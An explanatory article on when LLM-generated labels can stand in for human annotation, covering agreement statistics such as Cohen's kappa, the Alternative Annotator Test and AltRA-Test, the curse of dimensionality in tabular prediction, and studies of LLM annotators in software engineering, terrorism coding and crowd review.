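# When LLM-generated labels can replace human annotation, and where they fail on high-dimensional tasks

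## What an LLM label is, and what "high-dimensional" means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions and follow written instructions. LLMs are commonly used to label data. A label is an answer about an item, such as the topic of a news article, a quality score for a web page, the better of two replies, or the expected speed of a program under certain settings. People used to supply most of these labels, and they label slowly. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2025) collects reports from software engineering in which experts managed ten to twenty good labels an hour, for a few hours a week.

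An LLM label is an answer from an LLM that somebody uses as data. The annotator is the person or model that assigns the labels. The ground truth is the correct answer for an item, where one exists independently of what annotators think.

### Three uses

In the simplest case, the LLM's label is the final answer. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how 3,314 American news articles framed the 2022 mpox epidemic, including what they presented as the problem, who or what had caused it, how to judge it morally, and what to do about it. Traditionally, trained coders read each article against a codebook, which lists the frames and the rules for recognising them. An LLM can take the same codebook and article and return the frames. The researcher then counts the labels and reports the counts as the finding. Wrong labels stay in those counts unless somebody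 checks a sample by hand. In this study, the manual coders consistently outperformed the LLMs.

LLM labels can also serve as training data for another model, usually a much smaller one. For *LittleLearner* (2026), Li, Zeller and colleagues sorted a huge collection of web pages by school grade so that they could train a language model only on material that an American child meets by the end of fifth grade. Labeling the whole collection with an LLM would have cost about $46 million, so they had the LLM label a subset, trained small classifiers on those labels, and used the classifiers to sort the rest. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes the same approach for Hindi text, in which a cheap classifier was trained on an LLM's scores of 320,000 documents for educational value and toxicity. The LLM never processes most of the documents in such a pipeline, but its systematic errors can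 still affect their labels because the classifier may learn those errors.

The third use is to supply starting guesses for a search. MySQL, a database program, has about 260 settings, or "knobs", and the only sure way to learn how fast it runs with a given combination is to try it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large Language Model Good at Database Knob Tuning?*, tuned 20 of these knobs with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to choose what to test next. The method normally begins with random configurations, but they began with ten that an LLM proposed from a description of the knobs, the hardware, the workload and the database's current performance. Starting a search from prior knowledge is called a warm start.

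Each of those configurations still went through a two-minute test. The label is the speed measured in that test, not the LLM's guess that the configuration would do well, so a bad guess wastes a test but doesn't add a false result. Bad guesses can still harm the search. When it started from GPT-4-Turbo's proposals, the search peaked after 84 rounds, compared with 316 from a random start, but its final configuration was about 2% slower. With GPT-4o's proposals, the final configuration was 18% slower than from a random start, apparently because the ten proposals were too similar to give the search much information.

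In the tuning literature, "labelling" a configuration means running it and recording the outcome, which can confuse readers from other fields. Senthilkumar and Menzies call a table row unlabelled until that has happened, however confident an LLM's prediction of the outcome may be.

### Judgements and measurable facts

These uses differ in what happens to a label afterwards. A separate question is what would make the label right.

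Some labels record a judgement, and people are the standard for those. No instrument can measure how a news article frames its subject, for example. Kunjar and colleagues note that even the definitions of frames rest on individual interpretation, which is why researchers ask several coders to read the same text and check how far they agree. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates objective tasks, such as marking the names in a text, from subjective ones, such as inferring a psychological state from what somebody wrote. Full agreement is not the goal on subjective tasks, because trained coders disagree even when nobody has made a mistake, and the disagreement is partly a property of what they are measuring. One way to keep that disagreement in the data is to use "soft" labels. A "hard" label names a single category, while a soft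 label, in the terms of *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025), gives a probability for each category. If seven annotators in ten call a comment hostile, the soft label gives "hostile" a probability of 0.7.

Other labels predict a measurable fact, and they are correct only if they match the measurement. If an LLM and every database administrator agreed that a configuration was fast, but it ran slowly, they would all be wrong.

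The standard used to judge labels can change whether the LLM or the human looks better. In another part of the database study, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and a human expert to pick the ten most important knobs from a list of 100. Seven of their picks matched, so with the expert as the reference, GPT-4o made three errors. But when the researchers had an ordinary tuning program optimise each set of ten, GPT-4o's set gave the faster database. They attributed this largely to one mismatch, where GPT-4o had chosen the memory buffer for joining tables and the expert had chosen the maximum number of connections.

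Many labels fall between the two kinds. A published curriculum settles much of what belongs in fifth grade, but someone still has to decide whether a given web page fits it. *LittleLearner* tested its finished filter on reading materials that already had grade levels. The filter let through none of the material above fifth grade and only about 35% of the elementary material, which was a deliberate tradeoff. The grade levels used as the reference were also judgements, made earlier by educators.

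### Columns, categories and objectives

"High-dimensional" is an even looser term than "label", because at least three things about a labelling task can be numerous.

In a table where each row describes an item and each column holds one input variable, the number of columns is the input dimension. Here, "high-dimensional" means that this number is large, unless the text says otherwise. The number of possible labels is a separate quantity. A codebook may have three categories or eighty, and Xu and colleagues list trouble with a growing number of categories among the recurring errors of LLM annotators. The number of objectives is also separate, where objectives are the outcomes that a search tries to improve at the same time. *From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) gives the example of a software project that should deliver the most features in the least time, at the lowest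 cost and with the fewest defects.

These numbers vary independently. Senthilkumar and Menzies use one table about a database, with 38 inputs and one objective, and another about cars, with five inputs and three objectives. A news article has no columns in this sense, however many frames the codebook lists. The literature is not always careful about these distinctions. *From Brittle to Robust* summarises earlier work on annotating software as showing that LLMs fall short on "higher dimensional or ambiguous problems", but the tasks in that work had one answer per item, such as whether a warning about a piece of code was real. Difficulty with such judgements is weak evidence about how LLMs handle tables with many columns.

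The number of columns that counts as high varies. The tuning studies by Senthilkumar and Menzies, whose datasets have between 3 and 38 inputs, call fewer than 6 low, 6 to 11 medium and more than 11 high, although their tables mark three of the four datasets with exactly 11 inputs as high and the other as low. This threshold would be very low in other fields. *PLRTune* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also tunes databases, and after discarding unsafe and unsupported knobs it still had 150 candidates for the database program MySQL and 100 for PostgreSQL, another database program. A table of gene activity can have thousands of columns. Lecture notes from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, cite a definition that calls data high-dimensional when it has more variables than samples.

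Senthilkumar and Menzies concede that others draw the line between low- and high-dimensional problems elsewhere, but defend theirs because search methods behave differently on either side of it. Another defence is that their searches may use only a few dozen measured labels, and 38 columns with 25 measurements is high-dimensional even by the definition in the KTH notes. Still, their findings on "high-dimensional" problems cover only roughly 11 to 38 columns, and may or may not carry over to 150.

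### How an LLM predicts from a table, and what it competes with

An LLM can predict a label without being trained on the task, through in-context learning. The prompt contains examples with their answers, and the model infers a rule from them and applies it to a new item, while its weights (the internal numbers set by training) stay the same. A few-shot prompt typically contains one to five examples. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) instead puts every training row and every test row into a single message and asks for the class of each test row in one pass, with no tools or code allowed.

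Suppose that each row gives a database's cache size and number of threads, and that the label is "fast" or "slow". An LLM can use both the examples in the prompt and the words that describe them. A setting's name can help because the LLM's training text includes a great deal about "buffer pool size", but nothing about a setting called "x7". The LLM is usually compared with classical baselines, which are established methods that run on the same rows but use only the numbers. Most comparisons draw these baselines from four families.

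Nearest neighbours is the simplest method. To label a new configuration, it finds the most similar ones in the table, say the closest five, and takes the most frequent label among them. It has no parameters to estimate and needs no training, but it must store all the data (Meila, 2026).

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

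p(fast) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d))

Fitting the model means finding the weights w and the constant b that make its predictions best match the known labels. With two inputs, the boundary between "fast" and "slow" is a straight line. If the true boundary is curved, the model will miss part of it unless someone adds more inputs by hand.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. A single tree sorts rows through a series of questions, such as "is the cache larger than 4 gigabytes?", and assigns a label at the end of each branch. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the rows, considers a random subset of columns at each split, and takes a majority vote across the trees. Boosting builds its trees in sequence. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, 2009) describes it as repeatedly applying a weak classifier, one barely better than guessing, to modified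 versions of the data. In the classic version, each round puts more weight on the rows that earlier rounds got wrong.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar configurations have similar outcomes. For an untested configuration, it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near tested configurations and grows with distance from them. Both values can also guide a search. One common rule is to test the configuration with the highest μ + κσ next, where a larger κ gives more weight to uncertainty relative to the estimated outcome.

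### Why many inputs are hard for any learner

Nearest neighbours and Gaussian processes both rely on similar items, and with many inputs there may not be any. Suppose each item is a point in a cube with one axis per input, each axis runs from 0 to 1, and the points are spread evenly. To predict a new point's label, a method needs a neighbourhood that contains some data. If that neighbourhood is a smaller cube with side s, it fills s^d of the whole, where d is the number of inputs. To hold 10% of the data it needs s^d = 0.1, so s = 0.1^(1/d).

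| Inputs (d) | Side of a cube holding 10% of the data | Side of a cube holding 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 38 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The neighbourhood covers about a third of each axis when there are two inputs but 89% when there are twenty, so the "similar" items can then differ from the new one in almost any respect. Including a smaller share of the data does not help much. Bourel (2019) points out in *Curse of dimensionality* that a neighbourhood containing 1% of the data still covers 63% of each axis at ten inputs, and that an average over fewer points is noisier.

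The same problem arises with combinations. Twenty on-off switches have 2^20 possible settings, a little over a million, so 25 tests cover about one in 42,000. Statisticians call this family of problems the curse of dimensionality. A method can avoid it only by assuming something about the data. Logistic regression, for instance, assumes that one weighted sum fits everywhere, so it doesn't need examples close to each new case. An LLM reading the same rows has the same shortage of evidence, so a drop in its accuracy on tables with many columns would not by itself be evidence of a defect in LLMs.

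Real data, however, rarely fills the cube evenly. Sometimes the columns move together. An image of a handwritten digit has hundreds of pixel values, yet nearest neighbours can classify such images well. The course notes *Example: Handwritten Digit Data* suggest that this is because the images probably vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, so distances between them remain informative. In other cases, most columns hardly matter. Yang and colleagues report that for any one workload, a small subset of a database's knobs often dominates its performance. Trees suit this kind of data better than nearest neighbours do, because a tree can leave out useless columns, whereas every useless column adds noise to the distances that nearest neighbours rely on.

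A classical method can do well on a table with many columns when the underlying data is simple. Garnelo and Czarnecki created this situation by spreading two-dimensional data over as many as 64 columns. The LLM's accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while every classical baseline held steady or improved.

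## Testing whether an LLM can stand in for a human annotator

The obvious check is to have people and an LLM label the same items and count how often they agree. This is a sensible start when the labels are judgements and people are the standard. But raw agreement is misleading when one category is rare, and even with a better measure, researchers still have to decide how much agreement is enough.

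### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a person and an LLM each label the same 100 comments as hostile or not. Each labels six as hostile, but only one comment is in both sets. They agree on that comment and on the 89 that neither labeled hostile, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though the LLM missed five of the six comments the person considered hostile.

Cohen's kappa (κ) discounts the agreement that two annotators would reach by chance:

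κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the two annotators each kept using the categories at the same rate but assigned them at random. In the example, both would say "hostile" 0.06 × 0.06 of the time and "not hostile" 0.94 × 0.94 of the time, so p_e = 0.8872 and κ = (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. If each annotator had marked 50 comments "hostile" and they had again disagreed on ten, kappa would have been 0.8.

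A kappa score still doesn't settle whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. On a hard task, two careful people may reach only 0.5 with each other, and it would be odd to demand more of the LLM. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that none of the usual measures has an accepted threshold for replacing people. They propose comparing the LLM with individual annotators instead, to see whether it matches the group about as well as one of its members does.

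### The Alternative Annotator Test

For the alt-test, as they call it for short, at least three people label a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the LLM labels the same ones. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. Leave out one human. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining humans who gave the same label as the one left out, and the share who gave the same label as the LLM. (For numerical labels, the score is the distance from the others' numbers.)
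2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM scored at least as well as that human (ρ_f), and the share on which the human scored at least as well as the LLM (ρ_h). A tie counts for both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε (epsilon) is an allowance in the LLM's favour.
4. Repeat this for every human, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate ω, which is the share of humans against whom the LLM won. The LLM passes if ω is at least 0.5.

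The correction is necessary because each extra test adds another chance of a false win. The tests also depend on each other, because each human's labels are part of the standard used to judge the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for this dependence and keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to at most 5%.

Epsilon (ε) represents how much labeling quality a researcher will give up because the LLM is cheaper and faster than a person. With ε = 0.1, the LLM may trail the human by up to ten items in a hundred, less a margin for sampling error.

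Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and an LLM each mark 100 comments as hostile or not. With only two categories, the LLM beats a human on a comment when it agrees with the other two humans and that person doesn't. Each human beats the LLM when all three humans agree and the LLM contradicts them. Every other comparison is a tie. Say the LLM contradicts all three humans on 12 comments, and agrees with the other two against Ana on 6, against Ben on 11 and against Chloe on 18.

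| Human left out | LLM closer | Human closer | Tied | ρ_f | ρ_h | p-value at ε = 0.1 | p-value at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 12 | 82 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.17 | under 0.001 |
| Ben | 11 | 12 | 77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Chloe | 18 | 12 | 70 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

For three tests, the correction sets the p-value cut-offs at 0.009 for the smallest, 0.018 for the middle one and 0.027 for the largest. At ε = 0.1, only the comparison with Chloe meets its cut-off, so the winning rate is one third and the LLM fails. Without the correction, the p-value of 0.03 for Ben would also have counted as a win, and the LLM would have passed. At ε = 0.2, the LLM wins all three comparisons and passes.

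The labels are identical in both cases, and only the allowance has changed. With an allowance of 0.2, the LLM "wins" against Ana even though her labels were closer to her colleagues' labels twice as often as the LLM's were. A win therefore means only that the LLM is not worse than the annotator by more than the allowance, not that it is better.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most and set a more reliable standard. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four LLMs, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset above 0.3, and all four failed on every dataset but one below 0.05. Between those values, the choice of ε can determine whether a model passes. They accept any value the researcher can justify, for instance by the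 cost of annotation and the consequences of mistakes, and ask for that reasoning in the write-up. This is a much better safeguard if the researcher fixes the value before seeing the results.

### Results on ten datasets

The researchers ran the test on ten datasets with six LLMs from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral. The last two could not read images, so they sat out two datasets. These are the results when the prompt contained no examples:

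| Task | Human annotators | ε | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating implied by a restaurant review | Crowd | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about food, service, noise and ambience | Crowd | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Frames in climate news | Skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin-lesion images | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Relation between two associated words | Crowd | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support in replies to queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
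| Quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Description of abstract shapes | Crowd | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

That is 25 passes in 56 attempts. (The paper's text lists the skin-lesion task among those that almost all LLMs passed, but its table shows that two of four passed.) The overall verdicts also don't show how results varied within a task. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On the replies to teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine questions.

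The news summaries revealed a flaw in the test. Experts scored the summaries on four qualities, and for one of them, consistency, they gave the top score of 5 89% of the time. Mistral passed on consistency because it also gave mostly fives, although its scores for the summaries overall barely correlated with the experts'. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues concede that an LLM that always answered 5 would pass, because it would tie with the humans on most items. To address this instance of the rare-category problem, they propose giving more weight to items whose majority label is rare, so that each label counts equally overall.

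### When different people label different items

The alt-test compares the LLM with one annotator at a time, so each annotator must label enough items for a meaningful comparison. Crowdsourced annotators often label too few. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated ten pairs each, which was far too few for the individual tests to detect a win. This made the winning rate uninformative, so the study relied on the average of ρ_f across annotators, which describes how the LLM compares with them but doesn't set a threshold for passing. Other datasets don't record who gave each label, so the alt-test can't be used on them at all.

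*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the original test to such data. It compares panels of labels, so it works without a record of who gave each label. It uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to show how much the result varies. In each round, it draws items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It then copies this all-human panel, replaces one label per item in the copy with the LLM's, and measures agreement in both panels.

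The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of annotators and with ordered categories. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The LLM passes if the mixed panel is "non-inferior" in at least 95% of the rounds, meaning that its agreement drops by no more than a set margin. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If the humans reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel has to stay above about 0.56. If they reach 0.90, the margin is only 0.01.

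Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated annotators, where they knew every correct label and could set how often the "humans" and the "LLM" made mistakes. With 200 items, the test passed 98% of the LLMs that were more accurate than the humans and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate ones. On tasks with only two possible labels, it passed only 82% of the more accurate LLMs, even with 200 items. Letting each annotator label only a few items made no material difference.

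They also ran the alt-test on simulated data where every annotator labelled every item. At the same rate of wrongly accepted LLMs, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good ones than the alt-test did, especially when there were few items. They chose the 10% margin using the same simulations, which favours their test somewhat, but it still worked when they changed how the labels were distributed.

In tests of 18 LLMs on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pairing, 95 passed (47%), though picking the best of several attempts also makes passing by chance more likely. Whether a model passed depended most on the task. All eleven text models passed on restaurant ratings, and none passed on judging how persuasive an argument was or how lonely a writer sounded. Newer models still failed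 on some datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 with at least one prompting method, and two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on about half of the datasets they were tested on.

Among the LLMs that passed the test with 300 items, the typical model would already have passed with 111. This makes the test affordable, but it gives little indication of how many items are needed to be sure that an LLM should fail.

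On the nine datasets where both tests could run, they agreed in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, AltRA-Test passed nine of eleven LLMs and the alt-test passed none. Without correct labels, nobody can tell which result was right.

### What a pass leaves open

Both tests measure agreement with people, not correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, an annotator who always gives the majority label achieves the best possible score on their test. An LLM that corrected the majority's mistakes would therefore score lower than one that repeated them. If the LLM shares those mistakes, neither test can detect them, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. Agreement among several LLMs can help screen tasks, but it has the same weakness.

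How much this matters depends on how often the human annotators are right. Omar and colleagues could compare agreement with correctness on one set of images with known answers, where a human annotator was right 94% of the time on average. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompting method they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the humans, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Agreement with humans was therefore a good guide to correctness on this easy task, but the result gives little reassurance about tasks where people often go wrong.

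For tasks with known answers, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that scores the LLM and each human against those answers and sets ε to zero. In their example, an LLM scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20. The LLM beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

Weak annotators also set an easy standard. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) used the alt-test to check whether GPT-5-mini could label patterns inside language models as semantic or syntactic. Three people labelled 58 patterns, and their average kappa with each other was only 0.29. The LLM's average kappa with them was 0.44, and it won all three comparisons at ε = 0.1. This is decent evidence that the LLM was no worse than another annotator from the same group, but much weaker evidence that its labels were good, since the people often disagreed on the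 right label.

When human labels are close to random, an LLM that labels at random can pass the AltRA-Test. In simulations, such an LLM passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below 0.05, but never when agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets are below that threshold, including one of people's preferences between synthetic voices, where agreement was 0.01.

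Calderon and colleagues reply that their test measures the LLM relative to the available annotators. If those annotators are poor and the LLM is more reliable, it should pass, because the alternative is to hire more of the same annotators. They recommend using experts where possible, always reporting how well the humans agreed, and using a smaller ε and more items when agreement is low. They also admit that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators, and leave readers and reviewers to judge whether the annotators were suitable. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a pass is almost uninterpretable unless human agreement is reported with it.

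Finally, a pass holds only for the task, model and prompt tested. In the original study, none of the six LLMs passed on the news summaries without examples in the prompt, but GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro both passed on average when given four examples. Asking the models to reason step by step made the results worse in 45% of cases. Success on one task also doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Five of the six LLMs passed on frames in climate news, but manual coders consistently outperformed LLMs in Kunjar and colleagues' study of frames in mpox coverage.

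The result also depends on which annotators the LLM is compared with. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed AltRA-Test when Omar and colleagues pooled all 123 annotators. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three all narrowly failed among Latinx annotators. For studies of disagreement itself, the researchers also propose a stricter version, which an LLM fails if it makes the labels more consistent than people would. Even if an LLM passes on the right task with the right people, statistics computed from its labels can still be biased, because it can match people as often as they match each other and still make most of its errors in one direction.

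## Which annotation tasks LLMs do as well as people

In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT annotated text better than crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, usually without special training (*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*). *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) lists their paper among several that found LLMs equal to or better than crowd workers, but notes that most of these studies covered simple labelling that needed little complex judgement. Later researchers have also compared LLMs with professional programmers and trained analysts on tasks that people find hard. Their results vary so much from task to task that a general comparison of LLMs and people isn't very useful.

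### Ten tasks from software engineering

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, gave six LLMs ten annotation tasks that people had already done for earlier studies. The tasks came from five datasets:

- **Code summaries.** Programmers, hired at $60 an hour, rated 420 short descriptions of functions for accuracy, adequacy, conciseness, and similarity to another description of the same function.
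- **Variable names.** Eleven people rated how well 40 variable names fitted their values. A variable called "name" that holds the number 2.5 fits badly.
- **Causality.** Annotators decided whether each of 1,000 sentences from software requirements described a cause and its effect.
- **Similar functions.** Annotators compared 786 pairs of Java functions for similarity in their goals, operations and effects.
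- **Warnings.** Two people judged 200 code changes, deciding whether each had resolved a warning from a static analyser, which is a program that looks for likely bugs without running the code.

The LLMs received essentially the same instructions as the people, plus three or four worked examples. The table gives the average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) between pairs of annotators. It includes only the three strongest models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last two columns show how much of the work GPT-4 could take over without a statistically significant change in agreement.

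| Task | Two humans | Human and LLM | Two LLMs | Share of one rating per item | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: accuracy | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 100% | 33% |
| Summaries: adequacy | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 100% | 33% |
| Summaries: conciseness | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 100% | 33% |
| Summaries: similarity | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 50% | 16.5% |
| Variable names | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 100% | 9% |
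| Causality | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 60% | 30% |
| Functions: goals | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 100% | 33% |
| Functions: operations | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 100% | 33% |
| Functions: effects | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 100% | 33% |
| Warnings | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 50% | 25% |

The LLMs agreed with people more than people agreed with each other on the accuracy of summaries. Their agreement with people was about the same as agreement between people on adequacy, conciseness and variable names, and slightly lower on the three function tasks. It was far lower on the similarity of summaries, causality and especially warnings. The result for conciseness is weak evidence that the LLMs judge it well, since people hardly agreed with each other on it.

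Senthilkumar and Menzies based their remark about "higher dimensional or ambiguous problems" on this study, but the remark doesn't fit its results well. Ahmed and colleagues never varied the number of input variables. If "higher dimensional" only means that each item contains a lot of information, it fits the warnings, which needed the longest prompts, but the LLMs also did badly on the causality task, which used single sentences with a yes-or-no answer. "Ambiguous" doesn't fit well either, because the LLMs did about as well as people on conciseness, where people agreed weakly, and badly on the warnings, where people agreed strongly.

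A more likely explanation for the warnings is that the labels follow a convention, though Ahmed and colleagues did not test this. A warning counts as "closed" if it disappears from a later version of the program because somebody altered or removed the faulty code, but as "unknown" if somebody deleted the file or changed it in a way that may be unrelated. Two people who have learned this rule can apply it consistently. The LLMs barely agreed with each other, so they cannot all have been following the same rule, correct or not.

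### Deciding what to hand over

Ahmed and colleagues turned these results into a procedure for new tasks:

1. Label three or four items by hand and put them in the prompt as examples.
2. Have several strong LLMs label every item, and calculate how well they agree with each other.
3. If their alpha is above 0.5, let an LLM supply one of the human ratings for each item.
4. If it is lower, let the LLM supply one rating only for the items where it is most confident, and leave the rest to people.

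Confidence is measured as the probability the model gives its own answer. Using it to choose which items the model rates helped even on the tasks where the LLMs did badly. GPT-4 could supply one rating for up to 60% of the causality sentences and half of the warnings, starting with those where it was most confident, before agreement changed significantly. The saving also depends on how many people rate each item, since replacing one rating saves a third of the work when there are three raters but only 9% when there are eleven.

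The procedure takes little effort to try, but the evidence for it is limited. The 0.5 threshold comes from the same ten tasks, and it fails on one of them. The LLMs agreed with each other at 0.68 on the similarity of summaries, so under the rule an LLM would replace one human rating for every item, when only half of those ratings could be replaced. "No significant change" is also a weak standard. The variable-name dataset has 40 items and eleven raters, so replacing one rater could hardly have produced a detectable change, whatever the LLM answered.

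The procedure also doesn't justify removing people altogether. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could replace every rater on the items where it was most confident. It contradicted the human majority on some items even among the most confident 10%, except on the function tasks. They also warn that replacing more than one rater can inflate agreement, because LLMs agree with each other much more than with people. A study could then report excellent reliability that mostly reflects agreement between the models.

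### Experts coding terrorist attacks

Many annotation jobs involve more than rating a finished item. At the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks around the world, analysts first group incoming news reports by event. They then read each group and fill in variables such as the country, the type of attack and the number of people killed. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on both steps.

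For the sorting step, experts grouped 500 documents into 371 events. Gu and colleagues scored each automatic method by its precision (the share of its groupings that were right) and its recall (the share of the right groupings that it found). A common summary of the two is the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The database's existing software, which compares documents by their words, had a recall of 0.09. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.66 when it first split up news digests that covered several events and then compared documents in pairs, but it exactly reproduced only 203 of the experts' 371 event sets. An analyst who then works from a wrong set of articles may code a mixture of two attacks.

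LLMs were more useful in the second step. Experts coded nine variables for 212 events, with or without an LLM's suggested answers. The suggestions cut their time by 25%, and the experts accepted about 60% of them (the paper's main text says two-thirds). Experts who saw no suggestions still gave the same answer as the LLM more than 55% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. So the experts would probably have reached most of the accepted answers on their own. For these variables, the LLM's answers were a reasonable first draft, but the whole job still needed an expert.

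### When people review an LLM's suggestions

That arrangement relies on reviewers to reject bad suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether reviewers do this, in an experiment whose hypotheses they had preregistered. It involved 350 crowd workers (410 in another version of the paper) and about 7,000 annotations.

The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose any that applied from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A label became final if at least three of the five chose it. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted in the form.

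People took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful they were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group, so they had not stopped reading.

Their labels changed a great deal, however. The overlap between GPT-4's labels and the crowd's majority labels was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 as a developer might, using the human labels as the correct answers. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

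The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Without them, people labeled only four excerpts as mentioning basing vaccine decisions on data, the fewest for any personal motivation in the codebook. After seeing GPT-4's suggestions, people labeled 19 that way, the same number as for wanting to get back to normal.

Some of the added labels may be correct. People can easily overlook a theme when choosing from 20, and the experiment had no expert labels to check the additions against. But the result rules out using reviewed labels to measure the accuracy of the LLM that suggested them. Such labels would also make it too easy for that LLM to pass a replacement test. The reference labels have to come from people who haven't seen the model's answers.

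Specialists may be less swayed by an LLM's suggestions than crowd workers are. The terrorism analysts agreed with the LLM's answers only slightly more often when they saw them than they would have unaided, but they were mostly extracting facts, not interpreting what a speaker meant.

### Estimating what a group thinks

On some subjective tasks, the goal is to learn how a whole group would react. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) had people and LLMs estimate, for 120 online comments, what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each one toxic. The reference for each estimate came from at least 50 members of that group, who had said whether they personally found the comment toxic.

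A single GPT estimate was closer to the group's actual percentage than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's judgements, the GPT estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions.

This is less surprising given that an estimate's expected squared error is its bias squared plus its variance. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. If one randomly chosen woman answers yes (1) or no (0), her answer is an unbiased estimate of 0.6 with a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging the answers of k randomly chosen women reduces the expected squared error to 0.24/k. An LLM that always estimates 35% has no variance, so its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625. That is lower than the error from averaging three women's answers (0.08) and slightly higher than the error from averaging four (0.06), even though the LLM's estimate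 is 25 percentage points too low and wrongly implies that most women don't find the comment toxic.

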